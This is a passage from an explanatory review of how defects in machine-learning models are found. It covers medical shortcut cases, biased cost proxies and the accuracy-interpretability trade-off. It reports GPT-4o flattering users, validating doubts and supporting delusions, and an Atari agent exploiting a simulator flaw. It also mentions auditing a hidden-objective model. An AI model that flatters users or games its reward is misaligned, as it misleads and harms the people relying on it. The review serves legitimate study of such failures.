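These errors can distort the held-out tests that developers rely on. On the mislabelled examples, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. They had learned the systematic mistakes in the data, which raised their test scores. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled examples in ImageNet were six percentage points higher, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

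The audit took few resources and found errors that anyone can verify, which most attribution methods can't do. By contrast, when Adebayo and colleagues showed people influential training images, the images seemed only to make them more cautious about every model. But a label audit finds only wrong labels. The 20 Newsgroups messages about Christianity and atheism that misled Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier were labeled correctly, and the fault was in their headers. The tagged X-rays also have correct diagnoses, and a list of random numbers has no label to check. Finding faults like these requires a more specific search, which works best when something narrows it down, as a smaller set of data did for the agents auditing Anthropic's hidden-objective model.

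Deleting the faulty examples can have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which removing some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. Developers who delete the tagged X-rays would therefore have to test the retrained model again, preferably on patients from another hospital. They would also lose 475 of their 500 X-rays of ill patients, so masking the tags would probably be a better repair.

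## Defects that went unnoticed in real systems, and how they were found

Researchers who plant a defect know what to look for, but an accidental defect is found only if somebody happens to look in the right place, so it matters how people came to look there. Most of the best-known cases come from models that researchers trained on real data but never put into use, though a few come from products that affected millions of people.

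### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

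The project was also trying a less accurate method that learned readable rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered pneumonia so serious in asthmatics that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked well enough that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered asthmatics' risk of death.

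A held-out test couldn't reveal this, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care and tended to survive, so the prediction was correct. Testing on data from another hospital probably wouldn't have revealed it either, if that hospital treated asthmatics the same way. The models predicted the risk of death under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know the risk without admission. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get.

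The team assumed the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, since a weaker model had learned it from the same data, but nobody inspected the networks to check. They knew several possible repairs, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but gave up the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could correct that by changing one weight.

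Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds together curves for single features and ten terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not recognised as problems. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve also led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

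This is good evidence that a readable model can expose a fault nobody suspected, but it also suggests that people may not read such models thoroughly. The original team had readable rules and a readable regression and still didn't pick out lung disease or chest pain, although Caruana and colleagues don't report whether those earlier models contained the same patterns.

To repair the model, an expert has to choose a new weight for asthma. Setting it to zero would treat asthmatics as average patients, but doctors believe their risk without hospital care is much higher. The data can't show how much higher, because most of the asthmatics received aggressive treatment.

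### Horses and aeroplanes

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older kind of classifier that uses Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small image patches. Both recognised horses very well in photographs they had not been trained on.

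The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a model's output among the pixels of the image. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

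The held-out photographs had the same tags, so a model that relied on the shortcut still scored well on the test. People who use a benchmark of this size seldom look through all of it. To spot the problem, they would have had to notice both the tag and its absence from photographs of other objects.

The neural network had a different fault. It had learned to treat the padding around an image as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square images, so software padded the borders of the rest, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only with SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps, because the maps for aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

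An image model that built its answers from parts people could describe would probably have exposed the tag, since "text in the lower left corner" clearly has nothing to do with horses. The padding would have been harder to catch, because a reviewer who saw "plain blue at the border" might have taken it for sky.

The paper also describes a network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball ran back and forth over a high-scoring switch, and it never used the flippers. The defect was in the simulator, which allowed far more nudging than a real machine would. The heat maps gave a clue because they did not highlight the flippers, but anyone who watched a game could have noticed the trick.

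### X-rays that gave away the hospital

The invented example of the hospital tag has a real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. No hospital used these research models.

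A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both sources combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC on each training source separately was lower still, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It seems paradoxical that a model could do better on the combined X-rays than on those from either source alone.

The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH in about 73% of pairs, and ranking by hospital alone orders them correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same place, and guessing gets half of those right. A model that uses only the hospital should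 therefore have an AUC of about 0.86, and when Zech and colleagues tried this, it scored 0.861.

To confirm that networks use such differences, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia, but varied how many of those cases came from each of the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
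|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the held-out test, but they did no better on the Indiana data. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

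Another network, trained to name the hospital, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Masking the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

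Training on a single hospital doesn't fully solve the problem either. A network correctly identified which Mount Sinai department had taken each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers found the reason for the network's accuracy by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

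A readable model would probably not have helped with differences that are spread over most of the image and that nobody has a name for. A table of pneumonia rates by hospital, which requires no model, would have given a clear warning.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports an extreme version of the same fault. Early in the pandemic, many groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. These groups had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a model with 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as an arrow an author had drawn on a figure, also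 distinguished infected from uninfected patients.

The rebuilt networks did well on held-out images but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, left and right markers, and the edges of the image. To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. In the uninfected patient's image, the new marker multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the odds more. The test used only one pair of images, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but the comparison with random patches shows that the marker itself mattered.

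Simpler models, including logistic regression, showed the same drop in performance on outside data. The regression's inputs were 1,024 numbers computed by a neural network, so a person could read all of its weights and still not learn that it relied on arrows. Its failure therefore doesn't count against readable models.

Testing on outside data could miss shortcuts. Infected patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the image in both the original data and the Spanish data, so a model that used this shortcut would have kept part of its performance in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* cites models from other groups that had learned related shortcuts, telling children from adults or patients lying down from patients standing up.

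Because these were research models, the findings led mainly to advice. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both infected and uninfected patients. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for shortcuts directly in the datasets, using classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate infected from uninfected patients, the property is a possible shortcut. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can find only the kinds of shortcut that somebody has thought to test for.

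### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra care, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using 2013–2015 data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

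The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated a selection that gave equally ill patients an equal chance, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The defect arose because the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, not their need for care. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to how Black patients and the health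 system interact. Because the software accurately predicted these lower costs, it underestimated Black patients' need for care.

An accuracy test compares predictions with the target, so it can't show that the target is wrong. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten such products, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. The developers had also left race out of the inputs, but this didn't help because the inequality was in the quantity they were predicting.

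Human review did little to correct the scores. Doctors considered enrolling everyone who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, taken from diagnoses and lab results. They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

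A readable model would probably not have revealed this defect. Its weights would have shown, correctly, that certain diagnoses and past expenses lead to higher costs, and no single weight would have looked wrong. Anyone could spot the fault in the specification by reading that the software predicts cost and asking which patients get less care than they need. The obstacle to measuring the harm was secrecy rather than the model's complexity, since the work required linking the product's scores to medical records, which companies rarely let outside researchers do.

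Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined cost with health. By one measure, the new target removed more than four fifths of the bias.

### Faults in deployed language models

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints spread quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model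 had supported delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI blamed its training signals, which gave too much weight to the "thumbs up" that users can click after a reply. People like agreement in the moment, so training pushed the model towards agreeing with them.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The trial had the same flaw as the training, since both favoured whatever pleased users immediately. The Society of Actuaries had made a similar mistake when it judged cost predictions by comparing them with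 actual costs.

No one reported using interpretability to find or diagnose the fault. OpenAI inferred the probable cause from the changes it had made in training. The fault was plain in the chatbot's replies, so people could see it without an interpretable chatbot, and none of comparable ability exists.

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second report to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison fits Anthropic's report of September 2025 even better, because the three faults it described were ordinary software bugs in the systems that ran Claude:

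- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In early August it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the options the model chose from. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed it.

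Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent. The growing number of complaints in late August prompted an investigation, and engineers then found the causes by conventional debugging. The model's parameters were correct throughout, so even a perfect explanation of the network would not have revealed the bugs.

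A natural language autoencoder helped Anthropic trace Claude Opus 4.6's reply in Russian to its cause, but the strange reply had already exposed the fault.

### How the routes to discovery compare

| Fault | In use? | Where the fault lay | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | No | Choice of target | Readable model trained on the same data |
| Source tag means "horse" | No | Training data | Heat maps |
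| Blue border means "aeroplane" | No | Preparation of images | Grouped heat maps |
| Hospital predicts pneumonia | No | Pooled training data | Tests on data from elsewhere |
| Image source predicts COVID-19 | No | Pooled training data | Tests on data from elsewhere |
| Cost stands in for need | Yes | Choice of target | Comparison with medical records |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Yes | Training signal | User complaints |
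| Claude's answers get worse | Yes | Serving software | User complaints |

Explanations exposed faults only in models that were not in use. This may reflect limited access more than weakness in the methods. Researchers can make heat maps of their own models, but seldom of a company's, and a company that catches a fault before release has little reason to publish it.

Each method also misses some faults. Testing on data from elsewhere would expose the horse tag, but probably not the asthma pattern or the use of cost, because other American hospitals also rush asthmatics into intensive care and spend less on Black patients. Zech and colleagues give another example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs could learn to detect the tube instead. It might work on archived data from every hospital but fail in an emergency department,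 where new patients don't have tubes yet.

User complaints expose a fault quickly when the people it affects can see it, as they did within days with GPT-4o's flattery. But a patient who isn't offered extra nursing care has no way of knowing that an equally ill patient was. Experts can catch some of the faults that users can't see. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, medical specialists noticed that IBM's Watson had recommended that a cancer patient with severe bleeding be given a drug that could make the bleeding worse. IBM's engineers had trained Watson on hypothetical patients.

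Examining the target takes the least effort, and it could have alerted developers to the problems in the asthma, cost and thumbs-up cases. In each case, the developers were optimising something they could measure in place of what they wanted. But poor targets usually look reasonable. Cost and health are strongly correlated, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of cost reasonable. Someone still has to collect a second measure of the real goal and compare it with the target.

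As with planted defects, explanations were most useful for suggesting what to test. In both the horse and COVID-19 cases, heat maps highlighted a tag or marker, and editing that tag or marker provided evidence that the model relied on it.

### Faults that nobody has found

Case reports include only the faults that somebody found, which makes every method look better than it is. People who use heat maps find the kinds of faults that show up well in them, and people who develop a method choose which of its discoveries to publish. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, catalogues shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to cybersecurity and finance. The catalogue shows that the problem is widespread, but readers can't calculate a rate from it because nobody records how many faulty models passed examination.

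Researchers can also discover defects long after publication. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes networks that seemed to have learned how drugs bind to proteins. Later control calculations and explanations showed that the networks relied largely on memorizing similar compounds.

The pneumonia data are a rare case in which researchers went back to the same records and found problems that the first inspection had missed. In the 1990s, they saw from the rules that asthma appeared to protect patients from dying of pneumonia. Caruana (2017) asks what other bad patterns the rules had failed to show. In the curves of 2015, researchers found the same pattern for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and by 2022 Caruana was also listing heart disease and an obstructed airway.

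## Whether explainable models are less accurate

Researchers on the pneumonia project of the 1990s chose logistic regression over their neural networks, even though its AUC was 0.09 lower on one dataset. If readable models are usually that much less accurate, developers who choose them to avoid hidden defects have to accept more ordinary errors. Otherwise, much of the work of explaining black boxes is unnecessary, because developers could have used a model that needs no separate explanation.

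### A chart without data

The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In August 2016 it invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asserts an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It gives deep learning as an example of the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees as an example of the reverse, but offers no measurements. At a briefing for applicants the day after the call, DARPA showed a chart that plotted families of methods by accuracy and explainability, with one axis labelled "Explainability (notional)". David Gunning, who created the programme, and his colleague Aha reprinted the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), where they also call it notional.

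The chart wasn't based on an experiment, and DARPA didn't claim it was. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that people took it as evidence anyway. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she points out that the axes have no units and asks which algorithms anyone would use to reproduce the curve. Comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be unfair to decision trees.

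Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. But by reading the simpler models, the team found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In such cases, readability increases accuracy, but a comparison on fixed data can't measure the gain.

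*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), written at the end of that programme, reports some evidence that explainability can improve performance, because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from. The paper adds that this may not hold in every case.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions has four premises:

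1. Many datasets have a large Rashomon set of similarly accurate models.
2. A large Rashomon set probably contains at least one model that people can read.
3. Developers can find that model with a reasonable amount of effort.
4. A post hoc explanation of a black box is wrong in places, whereas a readable model is its own explanation.

If all four hold, a developer who trains a black box and then explains it has taken on a risk for nothing.

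*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests a simple way to test the first premise, which is to run several standard methods on the same data. If methods as different as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression get similar scores, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a readable model. The test gives only a hint, since similar scores could also mean that all the methods miss the same pattern.

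The second premise depends on how well simple functions approximate complicated ones. Suppose a good model's predicted risk rises smoothly from 10% to 50% with a patient's age. A staircase function with four steps can stay within 5 percentage points of that curve. If errors of that size barely affect accuracy, the staircase is also in the Rashomon set, and it is easy to read. If errors can't exceed 1 point, the staircase needs 20 steps. When several features interact, each additional feature multiplies the number of steps, and the model soon becomes too large to read. So the premise is plausible where the best model is close to a simple function, but a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee that it is.

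The third premise used to be the weakest. The standard tree-building program of 1984 chose one split at a time and never reconsidered, so its trees could be both larger and less accurate than necessary. Newer programs search for the best model overall. One of them, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training examples } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

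where $n$ is the number of examples and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. This problem is hard in the worst case, but on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a provably optimal list in under a minute.

The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that its false positive and false negative rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that requires more than 130 pieces of information.

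COMPAS also shows how complexity can reduce accuracy in practice. If clerks enter each of 130 items with a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one. But the comparison between COMPAS and a short list gives Rudin's argument only limited support. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would be readable if its owner published it. Matching it therefore shows that a short list can match a secret formula, but not that it can match the best that machine learning can do. The stronger evidence is Rudin's further claim that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending.

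### Why noise favours simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. Noise here means randomness in the outcomes a model has to predict. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after leaving prison because one finds a job and the other doesn't, and no model can predict that difference from the records.

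Suppose model A is wrong about 10% of cases and model B about 14%, and then a random 20% of the answers flip. When a share $\rho$ of the answers flips, a model's error rate changes from $e$ to $e + \rho(1 - 2e)$. A's error rate becomes 26% and B's becomes 28.4%, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. If the Rashomon set includes every model within 3 points of the best, this noise brings B into the set.

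The noise also makes the remaining gap harder to measure. On 1,000 test cases, the typical sampling error in A's measured error rate rises from 0.9 points to 1.4. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance of a model's errors rises with noise in this way, and build the rest of their argument on it:

1. Noise increases the variance of the errors.
2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data.
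3. Developers notice this on held-out data and switch to a simpler family of models.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one, so a readable model is easier to find.

The second step rests on a bound. If $R$ is the set of good models and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance among them, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every model $f$ in the set satisfies

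$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$

where $L$ is the true error, $\hat{L}$ the error on the $n$ training examples and $|R|$ the number of models in the set. More noise means a larger $\sigma^2$, and so a looser bound. A looser bound permits a larger gap but doesn't force one, so the researchers also checked the effect on data. When they added noise to four real datasets, decision trees of a given depth did show a larger gap, and the standard procedure for choosing a tree's depth picked shallower trees. They found the fourth step on 19 datasets, and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As Rudin and colleagues point out, the argument applies even if a complicated process produced the data, since a complex model would still fit the noise along with the pattern.

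This explains well why simple models do well on noisy data, but it doesn't fully support Rudin's conclusion. A model that is simpler in the theory's sense may still be unreadable. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 end points, and it may still be the best tree when noise rules out larger ones. Developers can also cope with noise by averaging many complicated models so that their random errors cancel out. Random forests, which nobody can read, work this way.

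Preferring simple models doesn't protect against shortcuts either. "Ill if there is a tag" is about the simplest model anyone could fit to the first hospital's X-rays. To prevent the shortcut, a person has to read the rule and object to it.

Agarwal, of the University of Waterloo, objects more generally, proving that in one formal framework every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. Rudin could accept this, because the improvement could be tiny and the Rashomon set includes models slightly worse than the best. Experiments are needed to measure how large the improvement is in practice.

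Rudin (2025) also narrows the claim in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separating noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending, from problems with almost no noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. When there is little doubt about the correct label, extra complexity can keep improving accuracy. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, but says they have made no progress on many noisy problems and can't. Some tasks don't fit neatly into either class. Doctors often disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, so the labels are noisy, but the input is a million pixels rather than a table of meaningful features.

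### Generalised additive models

The strongest readable competitor on tables is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve for each feature:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to predict, $x_1$ to $x_p$ are the features, $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve that training fits to the data. The function $g$ puts the prediction on a suitable scale. For a yes-or-no answer, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{1-p_{\text{yes}}}$, where $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability of a yes.

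Say a model of pneumonia deaths starts at $-2$, and its curves add 0.8 for a patient's age of 70, 0.6 for a fast heartbeat and $-0.3$ for asthma. The total is $-0.9$, which means a risk of 29%. Without asthma the total would be $-0.6$ and the risk 35%. A doctor can see that this model treats asthma as protective without using a separate method, because the $-0.3$ is part of the calculation.

Logistic regression is the special case of an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin considers it too simple for most problems. The risk of reoffending, for instance, should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't show. On the pneumonia records, the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 was slightly more accurate than a random forest.

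A plain GAM can't represent an interaction, such as a drug that harms only patients with kidney disease. Many versions therefore add terms $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for pairs of features, which people can view as coloured maps. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, so the software keeps only the most useful. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular version that builds its curves and maps from many small decision trees.

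Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps these programs learn are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know. Koike instead restricts each map to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, this method was about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and approached the accuracy of GAMs with unrestricted pairs. So even among models generally considered interpretable, making a model easier to read can lose some accuracy. A reviewer checking 30 curves and 20 jagged maps may miss the one that matters, much as most of the data scientists in Kaur's study missed the spike at age 38.

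### Comparisons on tables

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compares two readable and two black-box types of model on two policy problems: finding pupils in Portuguese schools who were at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax inspectors would know which homes to visit. The readable and black-box models performed similarly on general measures such as overall accuracy. The black boxes were better only on a measure tied to how the models would be used, the number of correct predictions among the 25% of cases with the highest predicted scores.

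That exception matters because a school that can tutor only a quarter of its pupils needs the model's top quarter to be right and gets little benefit from a correct ranking of the rest. Developers who compare readable and opaque models by overall accuracy could miss a difference that is important to the school.

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better, and found no significant difference. Users had to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. They did best with black boxes, with or without SHAP explanations. Many users who were shown a decision tree named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important. These results count against assuming that people understand a model because its type is considered interpretable, although the tasks don't measure whether an expert with plenty of time could find a defect.

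Broader comparisons have had mixed results. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) describes tests on nearly 100 datasets, in which a more explainable model was no less accurate about 70% of the time and less accurate in the rest. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, while boosted trees generally beat the networks.

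The GAM does worse in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. Each dataset counts as a game between two methods, and the one with the smaller error wins. A random forest with default settings is assigned a rating of 1000. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a newer model. The table shows three methods in their strongest versions, which combine several tuned models.

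| Method | Rating | Expected wins against the default random forest | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 96% | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 96% | 8.3% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1292 | 84% | 14.4% |

Based on these ratings, boosted trees should beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. But contrary to what DARPA's chart suggests, the additive model should beat the default random forest on 84% of datasets, and on 76% even with its own default settings.

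Ratings reflect which method wins, not by how much, so a method that was only slightly better on every dataset would still get the top rating. The last column gives a better idea of the margin. Suppose the best method on some dataset has an AUC of 0.90, so that its error by this measure is 0.10. If the averages in the table applied, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.891 and the EBM about 0.883. Whether a gain of 0.008 justifies using an unreadable model depends on the job, but it is far smaller than the 0.09 that the pneumonia project gave up.

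Newer models have raised the accuracy that explainable models have to match. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. To use it on a new problem, people give it labelled rows along with the rows they want predictions for, and it predicts without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a TabArena leaderboard with 99 entries, led by Kumo-Tabular with a rating of 1957. The paper's own model comes 11th with 1676. Ratings depend on which other methods take part, so these are not directly comparable with the EBM's 2025 rating. But the default random forest is still fixed at 1000, and a rating of 1957 implies beating it on more than 99% of datasets.

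This counts against the claim that complex networks can't make much progress on noisy problems, at least if many of the benchmark's tables are noisy. It doesn't refute the claim, since consistent wins can still be small. Tabular foundation models are also unusually opaque. Boosted trees fitted to loan data at least contain splits on its columns, while a foundation model's parameters are the same whether the table describes loans or tumours.

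*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the final step of tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted vote among the labelled rows, which a person can inspect. The user chooses how many rows share the vote. Over 55 datasets, the most accurate settings spread it over the equivalent of 11% to 29% of the rows, or at least 550 rows in a table of 5,000. Narrowing the vote to few enough rows for a person to read lowers accuracy, though the narrowed vote still beat an ordinary vote among the most similar rows by about 5 percentage points. The vote shows which rows the model treats as similar, but not why.

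The difference in accuracy varies so much between problems that developers have to measure it for their own. Rudin suggests that the law could require this. The stronger rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

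### Images and concept layers

Rules and curves are of little use for images, because a rule about a single pixel means nothing to people. Researchers who want an explainable image model therefore use a neural network to turn the pixels into features people can name, then restrict how the model gets from those features to its output.

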